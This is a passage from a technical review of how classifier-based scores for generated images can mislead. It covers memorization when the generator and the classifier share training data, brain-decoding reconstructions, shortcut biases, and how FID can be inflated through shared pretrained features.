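Comparing two versions of the same model avoids some of these problems. "Turbo" versions are faster because they need only a few steps to draw an image, and Adamkiewicz and colleagues ran them with four steps instead of 50. Switching from Stable Diffusion XL to its turbo version raised accuracy on new generated images from 83.2% to 99.2% and cut accuracy on real photographs from 30.5% to 10.3%. With the large version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, the same switch raised accuracy on generated images from 77.6% to 97.6% and cut accuracy on real photographs from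 28.2% to 15.0%.

### Density and coverage

To find out whether the newer models' images lacked variety, Adamkiewicz and colleagues used two measures that Naeem and colleagues proposed in 2020. Both measures start by placing every image in a feature space, in this case CLIP's. Around each real image $x_i$ is a neighborhood $B_i$ just large enough to contain its $k$ nearest real neighbors. For $N$ real images and $M$ generated images $g_j$,

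$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[g_j \in B_i], \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\text{some } g_j \in B_i].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Density is high when generated images fall where real images are packed together. Coverage is the share of real images that have at least one generated image nearby.

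The one-picture generator can score well on density but poorly on coverage. Suppose it copies one typical photograph from each of 200 classes, the real dataset has 100,000 photographs, and $k$ is 5. On average, a photograph lies in its own neighborhood and those of five others, so density is about 6/5, or 1.2, which looks excellent. But the 200 copies lie in the neighborhoods of only about 1,200 real photographs, so coverage is about 1.2%.

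In Adamkiewicz and colleagues' results, accuracy on real photographs was higher for generators with lower density and higher coverage. Many of the generators that performed poorly had high density and low coverage, which suggests that their images clustered around a few typical views of each class. The researchers describe pictures with a centered object and a plain or blurred background. Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Sana had both low density and low coverage, probably because their images also differed from real photographs in style or content.

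The researchers made the prompts more detailed by having a language model describe each real training photograph in two or three sentences and adding the description to the class name. Coverage rose, accuracy on real photographs improved, and the gap between the real-to-synthetic and synthetic-to-real scores narrowed. The models that had done worst with class names changed the most. These models follow prompts closely, so they may produce one typical picture from a one-word prompt but the scene described when the prompt is detailed. As in Fan and colleagues' experiment, the descriptions came from real photographs, which someone generating a dataset from scratch may not have.

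Texture is also a problem. Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained some classifiers only on shape, using maps of how far away each part of the scene is, and others only on texture, using patches of 9×9 pixels. Generated images were much closer to real ones as training data for shape than for texture, and detailed prompts barely improved texture. A classifier trained on real photographs may still recognize a generated goldfish by its outline when its scales are slightly wrong, but a classifier trained on such images may learn to depend on the wrong scales and then fail on real goldfish.

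### Choosing images one at a time

Developers sometimes generate far more images than they need and keep those that score best on a quality measure. In *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training*, Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh (2026) tested 16 such measures by training classifiers on the images each one selected.

The researchers trained a diffusion model on 8,012 real images of skin lesions from seven diagnostic classes. They then generated 275,472 images, using versions of the model from four points in its training and four guidance scales. They used each measure to select 8,012 of these images in the same class proportions as the real set. They trained the last layer of a Swin-B classifier on each selection and tested it on 2,003 real images. They reported macro F2, a variant of macro F1 that gives recall more weight than precision, because missing a cancer is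 worse than a false alarm.

| Training images | Macro F2 on real images |
|---|---|
| Real images | 0.542 |
| Lowest Fréchet distance, Inception features | 0.511 |
| Closest to the center of the real class | 0.500 |
| Lowest Fréchet distance, DINOv2 features | 0.485 |
| Random selection | 0.475 |

The Fréchet distance compares the average and spread of a set of generated images with those of real images in the feature space of a network such as Inception or DINOv2. Other measures rate images individually, but the researchers used this distance to choose one combination of model version and guidance scale, then drew images at random from that combination.

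Two of the 16 measures are related to the real-to-synthetic score, which was not among them. One rates an image by its closeness to the center of its class in real data, and the other by its contribution to the Inception score. Selecting by closeness to the class center did a little better than random selection, while selecting by Inception score did worse. Neither comparison is reliable on its own, because Kumarasinghe and colleagues trained only one classifier for each measure that rates single images, and results for random selection had a standard deviation of 0.021.

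The two Fréchet distances provide better evidence because the researchers repeated each selection 30 times. Images from the last version of the model scored best on both distances, but at a guidance scale of 1.0 for the Inception distance and 1.5 for the DINOv2 distance. The classifier trained on the less guided images scored higher, 0.511 against 0.485, which fits Fan and colleagues' findings. With a ResNet-50, though, the difference was only 0.008 and could easily be due to chance.

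No measure worked best for all seven classes, and five different selection rules led in at least one. Selecting images by Inception distance raised F2 for vascular lesions to 0.680, from 0.548 with random selection. For dermatofibromas, a benign skin growth, it gave an F2 of 0.137, compared with 0.156 for random selection. The second difference is uncertain because the test set had only 23 dermatofibromas, but the method clearly helped some classes much more than others.

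Desai and Narendra (2026) offer some evidence in *Discriminative Span as a Predictor of Synthetic Data Utility via Classifier Reconstruction* that variety alone does not make images useful. They studied five two-class tasks, such as telling horses from zebras, and made images of one class by altering images of the other. The number of independent ways the alterations changed the images had almost no correlation with the trained classifiers' F1 in two feature spaces, and a correlation of −0.31 in a third. They argue that the variation has to be relevant to the difference between the classes. The evidence is weak because there were only five datasets, and the paper's appendix describes test sets in which the altered class was also generated, so the F1 scores may not reflect performance on real images.

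### When a high score helps predict usefulness

Variety matters less when real images can supply it. Ravuri and Vinyals added BigGAN-deep images to the full ImageNet training set. They measured top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the classifier's five best guesses. Real photographs alone gave 92.97%. Adding some of the least varied generated images raised this by about 0.2 points, even though those images were nearly useless as the only training data. More varied images from the same generator lowered accuracy. The real photographs already covered the range of each class, so clean extra examples helped more than varied but flawed ones.

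The gain can be larger when real data are scarce. Kumarasinghe and colleagues added 8,012 randomly selected generated images to their 8,012 real ones, and macro F2 on a separate test set rose from 0.515 to 0.556. Using the images selected by Inception distance instead raised it to 0.570. Adding 20,000 random images rather than 8,012 made almost no difference (0.555).

When generated images will replace real ones, the score is most useful for comparing classes from the same generator with the same prompts and settings. It can also identify a generator whose images are mostly unrecognizable, as long as the evaluator has ruled out a harmless difference in style or noise as the cause of the low score. It is a poor way to choose between guidance scales, sets of prompts or modern text-to-image models, because these choices can change the variety of the images as well as how recognizable they are.

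A developer can check for missing variety by training classifiers on generated sets of different sizes. Fan and colleagues did this with Stable Diffusion and tested the classifiers on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of real photographs of the same classes. Images generated from class names at a guidance scale of 7.5 had a macro F1 of 0.780, and increasing their number from 1 million to 64 million raised accuracy from 25.2% to 26.9%. Images generated from captions at a scale of 2 had a lower macro F1 of 0.573, but the same increase raised accuracy from 45.3% to 55.0%. A classifier trained on 1.3 million real photographs reached 68.8%.

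## When the generator and the classifier share training images

A neural network is usually more accurate on its own training images than on new ones, and it may classify nearly all of its training images correctly. Generators sometimes produce near-copies of their training images. If the scoring classifier was trained on the same images, it can label a near-copy correctly because it has memorized the original, and the real-to-synthetic score then partly measures how well the classifier has memorized its training set.

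Suppose the shared training set contains a photograph of a deer labeled "horse". A generator given the label "horse" may reproduce the deer, and a classifier that memorized the wrong label will classify the copy as "horse". The evaluator then counts a match even though the image shows a deer. A classifier trained on other photographs would probably label it "deer".

### Scores above the real baseline

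Shmelkov and colleagues trained their scoring classifier on the generator's own training set, so they gave a rule for detecting memorization. The score should be close to the classifier's accuracy on held-out real images. If it is significantly higher, the GAN has memorized its training set.

The excess can be small even when every image is a near-copy. In their own experiments, the CIFAR-10 training photographs with faint noise added scored 95%, only 2.2 points above the real baseline of 92.8%. A generator that copied some of its images and drew the rest badly would show no excess.

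Generated images can also score above the baseline without being copies of training images. A generator with a high guidance scale produces few hard-to-classify images, so its images may score higher than real photographs.

A second classifier that was not trained on the generator's training images can help show whether a high score comes from very typical images or from copied photographs. Both classifiers label very typical images easily, but only the first was trained on the photographs that the generator copied.

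### How much sharing adds to the score

Let $m$ be the share of generated images that are near-copies. Let $a$ be the classifier's accuracy on its own training images, $b$ its accuracy on new real images, and $c$ its accuracy on the other generated images. If a near-copy is as easy to classify as the original, then

$$S_{\text{shared}} = ma + (1-m)c, \qquad S_{\text{disjoint}} = mb + (1-m)c.$$

The first score applies when the generator and classifier share training images, and the second when they don't. Sharing adds $m(a-b)$. Here are two invented cases in which 30% of the generated images are near-copies:

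| | Accurate classifier | Overfitted classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on its training images | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on new real images | 93% | 70% |
| Accuracy on other generated images | 80% | 55% |
| Score with shared training images | 86.0% | 68.5% |
| Score with separate training images | 83.9% | 59.5% |
| Added by sharing | 2.1 points | 9.0 points |

Both shared scores are below their real baselines of 93% and 70%, so Shmelkov and colleagues' rule would not detect the copying. The score exceeds the baseline only when $m$ is greater than $(b-c)/(a-c)$, which is 65% in the first case and 33% in the second.

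Training the generator and the classifier on separate images doesn't remove the whole effect of copying. The generator's near-copies are still essentially real photographs, so they raise the scores from 80% to 83.9% and from 55% to 59.5%. To measure how recognizable the generator's new images are, an evaluator needs the lower figures.

The problem is worst when data are scarce, because both $m$ and $a-b$ tend to grow. Classifiers overfit small training sets, which widens the gap between $a$ and $b$, and generators copy more from them. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) reviews other causes of copying, including duplicate training images and long training. Conditional diffusion models also memorize more than unconditional ones, and even random labels can increase copying.

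Their review also reports that generators are more likely to memorize rare classes than common ones, which an average over all classes can hide. Suppose 80% of a generator's images of a rare disease are near-copies of its training images, and the classifier recognizes 50% of new real cases and 30% of the other generated images. Recall for this class would be 46% if the generator and classifier had separate training images, but 86% if they shared them and the classifier recognized every near-copy.

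### How often generators copy

Much of the evidence comes from medical imaging, where datasets are small and a copied scan can expose a patient. Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, trained diffusion models on four sets of scans. They generated as many scans as each training set contained, then searched for training scans that had reappeared. In a version revised in January 2025, they report these results, with ranges where they tested two models:

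| Scans | Number in training | Training scans copied | Generated scans that were copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary arteries, CT | 242 | 40.5–43.8% | 83.1–91.7% |
| Knee, MRI | 904 | 40.2–48.2% | 76.1–87.4% |
| Brain, MRI | 1,000 | 24.8–30.8% | 37.3–51.0% |
| X-rays | 10,000 | 32.6% | 54.5% |

On average, the models copied 37.2% of the training scans, and 68.7% of the generated scans were copies. The second figure, which corresponds to $m$, is larger because a model can copy the same scan many times.

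To decide what counted as a copy, Dar and colleagues measured how similar each training scan was to its nearest match in a separate set of real scans, and set the threshold so that only 5% of these pairs exceeded it. This is a sensible reference, but the rates for coronary arteries and knees are probably somewhat too high, because a larger set is more likely to contain a close match by chance. Those two datasets had only 58 and 226 separate real scans, compared with 242 and 904 generated ones. For brains and X-rays, the real and generated sets were the same size, and the rates were still far above 5%.

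A person also judged 100 pairs from each dataset and model checked. The automatic search found between 80.6% and 100% of the pairs that the person called copies, and it wrongly flagged between 5.3% and 14.5% of the others.

Generators other than diffusion models can also copy training images. A transformer-based generator copied 40.2% to 58.3% of the training scans in the three 3D datasets, while a GAN trained on the X-rays produced reasonable images and essentially no copies. Dar and colleagues found that larger training sets, smaller models and random alterations of the training images reduced copying, while overtraining increased it.

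*CRAFT* (2026), which presents a method for fine-tuning medical image generators, reports no copying, even from a dataset with only 454 training images. It compared each generated image with every training image using SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images, and no score exceeded 0.95. This is a much stricter standard for copying than the one Dar and colleagues used. Many of their copied knee scans kept the original's overall structure but differed in fine detail, so the SSIM test might have missed them. Copying rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

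### How images come to be shared

The simplest way for a generator and a classifier to share training images is to train both on the same set, as Shmelkov and colleagues did on purpose. Sharing can also happen by accident when an evaluator uses an existing classifier. Lin and colleagues' melanoma generator and scoring classifier probably learned from many of the same 2018 images, so near-copies of those images could account for some of the 83.3% recognition rate, although that rate was well below the baseline.

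Generated images can depend on the classifier's training images even when the generator was trained on a separate set. *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling* used separate sets of chest CT slices to train its image generator and its classifiers. However, the sampler, which chooses the compressed codes that the generator turns into new images, was fitted to the classifiers' training set. The paper therefore compared its 38,000 generated slices with both training sets, each containing 200,000 slices.

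**Several images of one patient.** The generator may learn from one slice of a patient's tumor and the classifier from the next slice. The two training sets then share no images, but if the generator produces a near-copy of its slice, that copy closely resembles the slice the classifier has memorized. Sharing patients raised the mean recall of Li and Oluwadare's ResNet-50 on brain scans by 4.3 points, which gives an idea of the size of this effect. If 30% of a generator's scans were near-copies, the same advantage on those scans would add about 1.3 points to the score.

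Splitting by patient prevents this, but some public datasets don't identify patients. Noriega Cedeño (2026), in *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?*, removed exact duplicates from a collection of 6,000 brain scans but could not establish that the training and test sets came from different people.

A text-to-image model may have been trained on billions of web images, and benchmarks such as ImageNet also took their photographs from the web. The generator may therefore have been trained on the classifier's training images, and the evaluator usually can't check the generator's full training data. Kumarasinghe and colleagues cite work by Carlini and colleagues, who extracted over a thousand training images from diffusion models. This shows that such models can reproduce training images. But Carlini and colleagues were searching for copies, so their count doesn't measure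 how often ordinary prompts produce them.

The evaluator can check for this leak by searching the classifier's training images for near-copies of the generated images. This doesn't require the generator's training data, because the classifier's memorization can raise the scores only of near-copies of images it was trained on. Alternatively, the evaluator can train a second classifier on photographs taken after the generator's release.

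Training the generator on the test images distorts the synthetic-to-real score most, because a classifier trained on near-copies of the test set is then tested on the originals. It also makes the real baseline less useful. The classifier scores near-copies of the baseline images about as well as the originals, so the generated set looks closer to real images than it would if only the generator's new images were scored.

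Shmelkov and colleagues kept test images out of GAN training and noted that a number of GAN papers had not. Even an official split may leave test images in the training set. In the brain scan collection, Noriega Cedeño found that 104 of the 5,000 training images were also in the test set of 1,000. Of these, 97 showed meningiomas, a type of brain tumor. If each matched a different test image, almost a third of the 306 meningioma images in the test set were also in the training set.

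### Images reconstructed from brain signals

In brain-decoding research, volunteers look at pictures while a machine records their brain activity, and a model called a decoder tries to recreate each picture from the recording. Researchers then often use a pretrained image classifier to judge whether class information got through to the recreated pictures.

In *Verifying Design through Generative Visualization of Neural Activities*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2021) ran the real-to-synthetic test. They recorded electrical activity from the scalp (EEG) while people viewed 50 images in each of 50 categories, then trained a GAN to generate images from features of the recordings. They ran a classifier trained on real images on 1,500 generated images per class and measured its precision, recall and F1. F1 was highest for phones and lowest for Coke.

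The paper does not describe separate sets of images for the GAN and the classifier. With so few real images per category, the GAN could have memorized many of them. Copies of those images would score well as long as the brain features identified the category. The score could then show that the brain features carried the category, but not that the generated images contained any other information about what the person saw.

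Even the category of a generated image may not come from what the person saw. Li, Johansen and Ahmed (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, examined an influential EEG dataset in which volunteers saw all the images of one class in one block. EEG signals drift slowly, and the training and test recordings came from the same blocks, so a classifier could recognize the block instead of the object. When the researchers showed the classes in random order, the method failed. *Object classification from randomized EEG trials* (2020) calls the original result, 82.9% accuracy on forty classes, "severely overinflated", and lists many later papers that used the same data.

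Later decoders use functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, and diffusion models, which generate realistic pictures. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) tested two such methods on the Natural Scenes Dataset, a standard collection of brain scans. They found that the dataset's pictures fell into only about 40 groups, such as giraffes, airplanes and tennis, with considerable overlap between the training and test pictures.

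To test whether a decoder could handle a group it hadn't seen, researchers removed one group at a time from the training set and checked whether the image features predicted from brain activity were closest to the correct group. Accuracy was often 0%, compared with 2.5% by chance. The predictions tended to fall in groups the decoder had been trained on.

A common score barely registered this failure. In pairwise identification, the evaluator checks whether a prediction is closer to the correct picture than to another test picture, so chance is 50%. Accuracy often stayed above chance when the correct group was missing from training. Shirakawa and colleagues explain how category knowledge alone can inflate this score. Suppose there are $k$ equally common categories, and the method identifies the right picture with probability $q$ when the two pictures come from different categories but only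 guesses when they come from the same one. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{k}\times 0.5 + \left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)q.$$

When $q = 1$, accuracy is 75% with two categories and 98.75% with 40, even though the method can't distinguish one giraffe picture from another.

They also shuffled the brain data so that it no longer contained information about the pictures. They then generated five images for each test picture and kept the best match, as one of the original studies had done, and still obtained some convincing reconstructions. They argue that recent results may be mainly a blend of classification into trained categories and details made up by the diffusion model. If so, the brain data does provide class information for familiar categories, but most of the visible detail comes from the generator.

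In *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) repeated the removal test with three decoders, four volunteers and twelve broad concepts such as "animal". They removed every picture of a concept from one volunteer's training data. They measured pairwise identification with Inception features, and also object recall, which uses object detectors to check whether the right object appeared in the reconstruction.

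| Decoder | Inception identification, concept in training | Inception identification, concept removed | Object recall, concept in training | Object recall, concept removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-Diffuser | 90.2% | 81.2% | 0.330 | 0.073 |
| MindEye2 | 95.9% | 88.5% | 0.443 | 0.096 |
| Brain-IT | 97.3% | 94.9% | 0.495 | 0.312 |

MindEye2 lost 78% of its object recall, but its Inception identification score fell by only 7.4 points. An evaluator who looked only at that score would have missed most of the failure. This supports Shirakawa and colleagues' criticism, though the criticism doesn't apply equally to every decoder. Brain-IT lost 37% of its object recall. Both decoders had learned from other volunteers who saw the removed concept, so this access alone doesn't explain the difference.

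Kim and colleagues also trained a second model to predict a volunteer's brain response to new pictures of the missing concept. Adding these predicted responses to the decoder's training data recovered between 40% and 78% of the lost object recall, depending on the decoder.

For experiments like these, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, recommend running the whole analysis on data that contain no signal, including any step that selects the best images. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, propose a control within each category. If swapping the brain recordings for two giraffe pictures doesn't change the score, the score reflects the category rather than the particular picture. Splitting the data by category also helps. For example, *Brain-to-Image Generation* (2026) uses 1,489 concepts for training and a different 165 for validation.

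### Training twin classifiers

For an ordinary image generator, an evaluator can measure the effect of shared images directly:

1. Divide the real images into sets A, B and C, keeping each patient or other source in one set. Make A and B the same size, with the same mix of classes.
2. Train the generator on A.
3. Train one classifier on A and an identical one on B.
4. Run both classifiers on the same generated images and on the real images in C.

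If $S$ is a classifier's score on the generated images and $R$ its score on C, the effect of sharing is approximately

$$D = (S_A - R_A) - (S_B - R_B).$$

Subtracting the baselines corrects for one classifier being better than the other. In the invented examples above, $D$ would be 2.1 points in the first and 9.0 in the second. The gap between the first classifier's accuracy on A and on C is 7 points in the first example and 30 in the second. Dividing $D$ by this gap gives 30% in both, which is the share of images that were near-copies.

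$D$ gives only a rough estimate of copying. The generator and the first classifier may also have learned the same accidental patterns in A, which would raise $D$ without any near-copies. A shortcut present in both A and B helps both classifiers, so $D$ doesn't reveal it.

Detecting a small difference takes many images. Suppose that on 10% of the generated images, exactly one of the two classifiers is right. With 1,000 images, the 95% margin for $S_A - S_B$ is about 2 points either way, so a difference of 2.1 points would be barely detectable. With 10,000 images, the margin is about 0.6 points. The evaluator should also train several classifiers on each set.

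The main drawback is that the generator trains on only part of the data, so it may copy its training images more than the version people will use. If the final generator has already trained on all the data, the evaluator can collect new images for B and C. These should come from the same source as the originals, or $D$ will partly measure differences between the sources.

### Searching for near-copies

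The twin classifiers show how much sharing changes the score, but not which images are responsible. To identify them, the evaluator looks up the training image most similar to each generated one. Every generated image has a closest match, even if it isn't a copy, so the evaluator also needs to know how similar two unrelated real images can be.

Finding the nearest training image for each held-out real image as well provides a good baseline. Both searches then cover the same training set, which avoids the unequal comparison in two of Dar and colleagues' datasets. If 5% of held-out images and 35% of generated images exceed some level of similarity, then roughly 30% of the generated images are closer to the training set than ordinary resemblance would explain. *CRAFT* makes a comparison of this kind and reports that its generated images were about as close to held-out images as to training images,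 which is evidence against copying. Kumarasinghe and colleagues cite an earlier test by Meehan and colleagues that also uses three sets of images.

Pixel comparison can miss a copy of a training image that is slightly shifted or rotated. Networks built to detect copied photographs handle such changes better, but they may overlook the small anatomical details that distinguish two patients. The chest CT researchers used both methods, after testing them on simulated copies of real scans. Pixel comparison reliably found copies with the same layout, while the network also found those that had been moved or reshaped. Scardace and colleagues trained a network for brain scans. On their benchmark, its macro F1 was on average 33 points higher than existing methods when the scans were aligned, and 46 points higher when they were distorted.

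Comparing whole images can also miss a copied part. *Generating multi-pathological and multi-modal images and labels for brain MRI* reports that generated tumors resembled training examples more closely than the healthy anatomy did. A generated brain may look original overall even though its tumor, the part that identifies the class, is copied. It makes sense in such tests to search for matches to the tumor region as well.

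The evaluator should then look at the closest pairs. In *Expert Validation of Synthetic Cervical Spine Radiographs* (2025), two researchers independently reviewed the 100 most similar pairs of real and generated X-rays. They had decided in advance what would count as memorization, such as near-identical outlines of the vertebrae.

Some reports, such as *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models* (2025), give the share of training images that the generator copied. That share is useful for judging privacy, but the effect on the score depends on the share of generated images that are copies. If a generator copied one of 10,000 training images and produced it every time, it would have copied 0.01% of the training images, but 100% of the generated images would be copies.

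### Scoring again without the near-copies

The evaluator's last step is to remove the near-copies and recalculate the score. In the invented examples, this would lower the shared scores from 86.0% to 80% and from 68.5% to 55%. The new scores are the classifier's accuracies on the images that the generator did not copy.

The search will also flag some very typical images that aren't copies, and removing these easy images can make the score too low. The evaluator should apply the same similarity cutoff to the held-out real images and recalculate the baseline. If both scores fall by about the same amount, the removed images were probably just easy. If the generated score falls much further, copying is the more likely explanation.

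It is best to do this for each class and report how many images remain. A rare class may lose most of its images and have too few left for a reliable score. In that case, the evaluator can generate more images and repeat the search.

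## When the generator and the classifier share biases

Training the generator and the classifier on separate images keeps the classifier from memorizing the images the generator copies, but both models can still learn the same shortcut. If a scanner leaves a mark on most X-rays of sick patients, the mark will be common in that group in both halves of a random split. A generator trained on one half can then learn to draw the mark, and a classifier trained on the other can learn to treat it as a sign of sickness.

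Suppose half the patients are sick, and the mark appears on 90% of their X-rays but on only 10% of the healthy ones. A generator learns to draw the mark on every image requested as "sick" and on none requested as "healthy". It draws the anatomy at random, so the lungs look diseased equally often under either label. Here are invented results for two classifiers:

| Classifier | Real X-rays | Generated X-rays |
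|---|---|---|
| Uses the mark | 90% | 100% |
| Uses the anatomy | 80% | 50% |

An evaluator with only the first classifier might conclude that the generated X-rays show disease more clearly than real ones. The generated images do carry one full bit of class information in Shannon's sense, but all of it is in the mark. In the real X-rays, the mark carries about 0.53 bits.

The checks for near-copies don't help, because none of these images is a copy. Twin classifiers trained on different halves of the data would both use the mark, so both would score 100%.

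A score above the baseline would at least look suspicious. But if the generator drew the mark exactly as often as it appears in the training data, the first classifier would score 90% on both sets. This would look like an ideal result, even though the anatomy would still be random.

Learning the anatomy as well might not change the classifier's answers. Suppose the anatomy points to the right diagnosis 80% of the time, independently of the mark within each class. If an X-ray has the mark but the lungs look healthy, the chance that the patient is sick is

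$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} = 69\%.$$

The best possible classifier would therefore follow the mark whenever it disagrees with the anatomy, so it would give the same answers as if it used the mark alone. In real patients, the strength of the anatomical evidence varies, so a classifier might sometimes overrule the mark. However, *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) cites theoretical work suggesting that standard training favors shortcuts even when they predict the label less reliably than the features that define the class.

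### Shortcuts in real datasets

Scanner marks are one of several known problems in medical images. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) lists scanning equipment, scanning protocols, hospital tags and medical devices as common sources of shortcuts. For example, a classifier can identify a lung condition from the tube doctors insert to treat it, without using the lungs in the image. Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIMM-X* that one medical dataset can contain several shortcuts.

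In ordinary photographs, the shortcut is often the background. *Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations* (2024) gives the example of a classifier trained on many pictures of cats on beds that then labels a dog on a bed "cat".

Researchers have built benchmarks with strong shortcuts to measure how much the shortcuts harm classifiers. In Waterbirds, the background (land or water) matches the type of bird in 95% of the training images. In BFFHQ, a set of faces labelled "young" or "old", 99.5% of the training images show young women or old men. *Diffusing DeBias* (Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues, 2025) reports that classifiers with ordinary training reach 62.6% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background in Waterbirds, and 60.1% on young men and old women in BFFHQ, where guessing would give 50%.

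BFFHQ also shows how baseline accuracy on real images can hide a classifier's reliance on a shortcut. All 1,000 of its validation images follow the usual pattern, so a classifier that used only gender would score 100% on them. The same classifier would score 50% on the test set, which has equal numbers of each combination.

### Generators that reproduce or strengthen shortcuts

A conditional generator learns whatever correlates with a label in its training data. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026) argues that accidental correlations therefore inevitably bias the output of standard methods.

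Ciranni and colleagues used this tendency. They trained diffusion models on Waterbirds, BFFHQ and other biased datasets, then generated 1,000 images per class. Two people screened the images and confirmed that the models had reproduced the shortcut. Automatic captions for the generated birds also often mentioned land and water.

A generator can strengthen or weaken a shortcut depending on how it is run. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on handwritten digits whose background color matched the digit 90% of the time. In the images it generated, the match rate was below 90% when the model used few steps and above 90% when it used many. The researchers suggest that numerical errors in the short runs push some images away from the usual pattern.

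They also prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 with "a portrait photo of a lawyer" and found that 94.9% to 98.7% of the images showed the stereotypical gender, depending on the number of steps. As the steps increased, a measure of image quality soon levelled off but the bias kept growing, so an evaluator who measured only quality would have missed the change.

Raising the guidance scale strengthened the shortcuts too. The approximate formula for guidance given earlier explains why. Suppose the X-ray generator has learned the correct 90% and 10% rates, and its implied label depends only on the mark. At guidance scale $w$, the share of "sick" images with the mark is

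$$\frac{0.9^w}{0.9^w + 0.1^w}.$$

The mark appears in 90% of generated images at a scale of 1, 98.8% at 2 and 99.9% at 3, so a modest scale can make a frequent mark nearly universal.

Not every apparent increase comes from the model, though. Seshadri and colleagues, cited by Roos and colleagues, studied gender stereotypes in Stable Diffusion and found that much of the apparent amplification disappeared once they accounted for the difference between short test prompts and the detailed captions used in training.

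### Shared pretrained features

Models can also share biases because they were built on the same pretrained network. In Marwood and colleagues' "nails" example, Stable Diffusion, which uses part of CLIP, drew screws and bolts, and CLIP accepted most of them as nails. A scoring classifier based on CLIP would have counted such images as correct.

Most of the research on this problem concerns the Fréchet distance rather than accuracy. Its formula uses the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the features of real ($r$) and generated ($g$) images:

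$$FD = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

Lower is better. When the network is Inception, the result is the Fréchet Inception distance, or FID.

ImageNet has no class for faces. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) found that FID on generated faces was most sensitive to regions outside the face, where Inception detected objects such as seat belts and bow ties.

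They then tried to lower FID without changing the generator. In one test, they chose generated images so that Inception's top labels occurred as often as they did in the real photographs. In a stronger test, they generated 250,000 candidates and sampled from them with weights that minimized FID. For each selection, they recalculated the distance with three other networks.

| Network used for the distance | Trained to predict ImageNet labels | Change after matching top labels | Change after minimizing FID |
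|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Yes | −11.3% | −66.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | −8.5% | −37.0% |
| SwAV | No | −0.7% | −12.7% |
| CLIP | No | −0.7% | −4.3% |

FID fell by two-thirds, which would normally mean a dramatic improvement, but the selected faces looked no better. Much of the false improvement also appeared with ResNet-50, which has a different architecture from Inception and played no part in the selection. Both networks had been trained on the same 1,000 labels. Changing the architecture is therefore a weak check if the training data and labels stay the same.

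The same thing can happen by accident. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared Projected FastGAN, whose discriminator uses a network pretrained on ImageNet, with StyleGAN2, which doesn't use one. The two had similar FIDs, but Projected FastGAN's faces were visibly more distorted. StyleGAN2 scored better when the distance was calculated with CLIP features instead, which matched the visible difference in quality.

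*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes generators trained to minimize the Fréchet distance directly. They reached an FID of 0.72 on ImageNet, compared with 1.68 for real validation photographs. By that measure, the generated images were closer to the training photographs than the validation photographs were.

Yang and colleagues also trained copies of one smaller generator with different networks and scored every copy with each network. They divided each copy's distance from the training set by the distance for real validation photographs, so a value of 1.0 means the generated images are as close to the training set as those photographs are.

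| Network used in training | Inception ratio | DINOv2 ratio | SigLIP ratio | CLIP ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 1.98 | 10.13 | 31.03 | 23.30 |
| Inception | 0.48 | 7.52 | 26.02 | 21.07 |
| DINOv2 | 2.91 | 2.11 | 16.92 | 15.83 |
| SigLIP | 4.60 | 4.27 | 3.61 | 10.84 |

Each of the three copies of the generator did best on the network used to train it. The copy trained with Inception scored better than real photographs on Inception's measure. On the measure from CLIP, which was not used to train any of the copies, its distance was 21 times that of real photographs, and it ranked last of the three. People still preferred real photographs to images from generators trained with three networks together.

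In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) isolated the problem by leaving a generator unchanged and adding one learned noise pattern to its images. The noise was plainly visible, yet it improved FID from 3.31 to 2.56. In a separate training run, the Inception-based distance improved by 29.4% while the CLIP-based distance worsened by 8.5%.

None of these experiments measured how often a classifier gave the requested label, so they do not show how much shared features would raise a real-to-synthetic score. But Kynkäänniemi and colleagues point out that Inception computes its class scores from the features used for FID with a single linear layer. If a generator learns to match those features, Inception could easily assign the requested label more often, whether or not the images improve.

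Sharing a network doesn't always distort the result. *Improving Statistical Fidelity for Neural Image Compression with Implicit Local Likelihood Models* (2023) describes a compression method trained with an ImageNet-type network. The method's improvement remained when the results were recalculated with SwAV features.

### Classifiers built into the generator

Some generators learn directly from a classifier's answers. In Odena and colleagues' GANs, the discriminator's built-in classifier contributed this part of the training objective:

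$$L_C = \mathbb{E}[\log P(C=c\,|\,X_{real})] + \mathbb{E}[\log P(C=c\,|\,X_{fake})],$$

where $c$ is the correct or requested class. A second part, $L_S$, measured how well the discriminator separated real images from generated ones. Training pushed the discriminator to increase $L_S + L_C$ and the generator to increase $L_C - L_S$.

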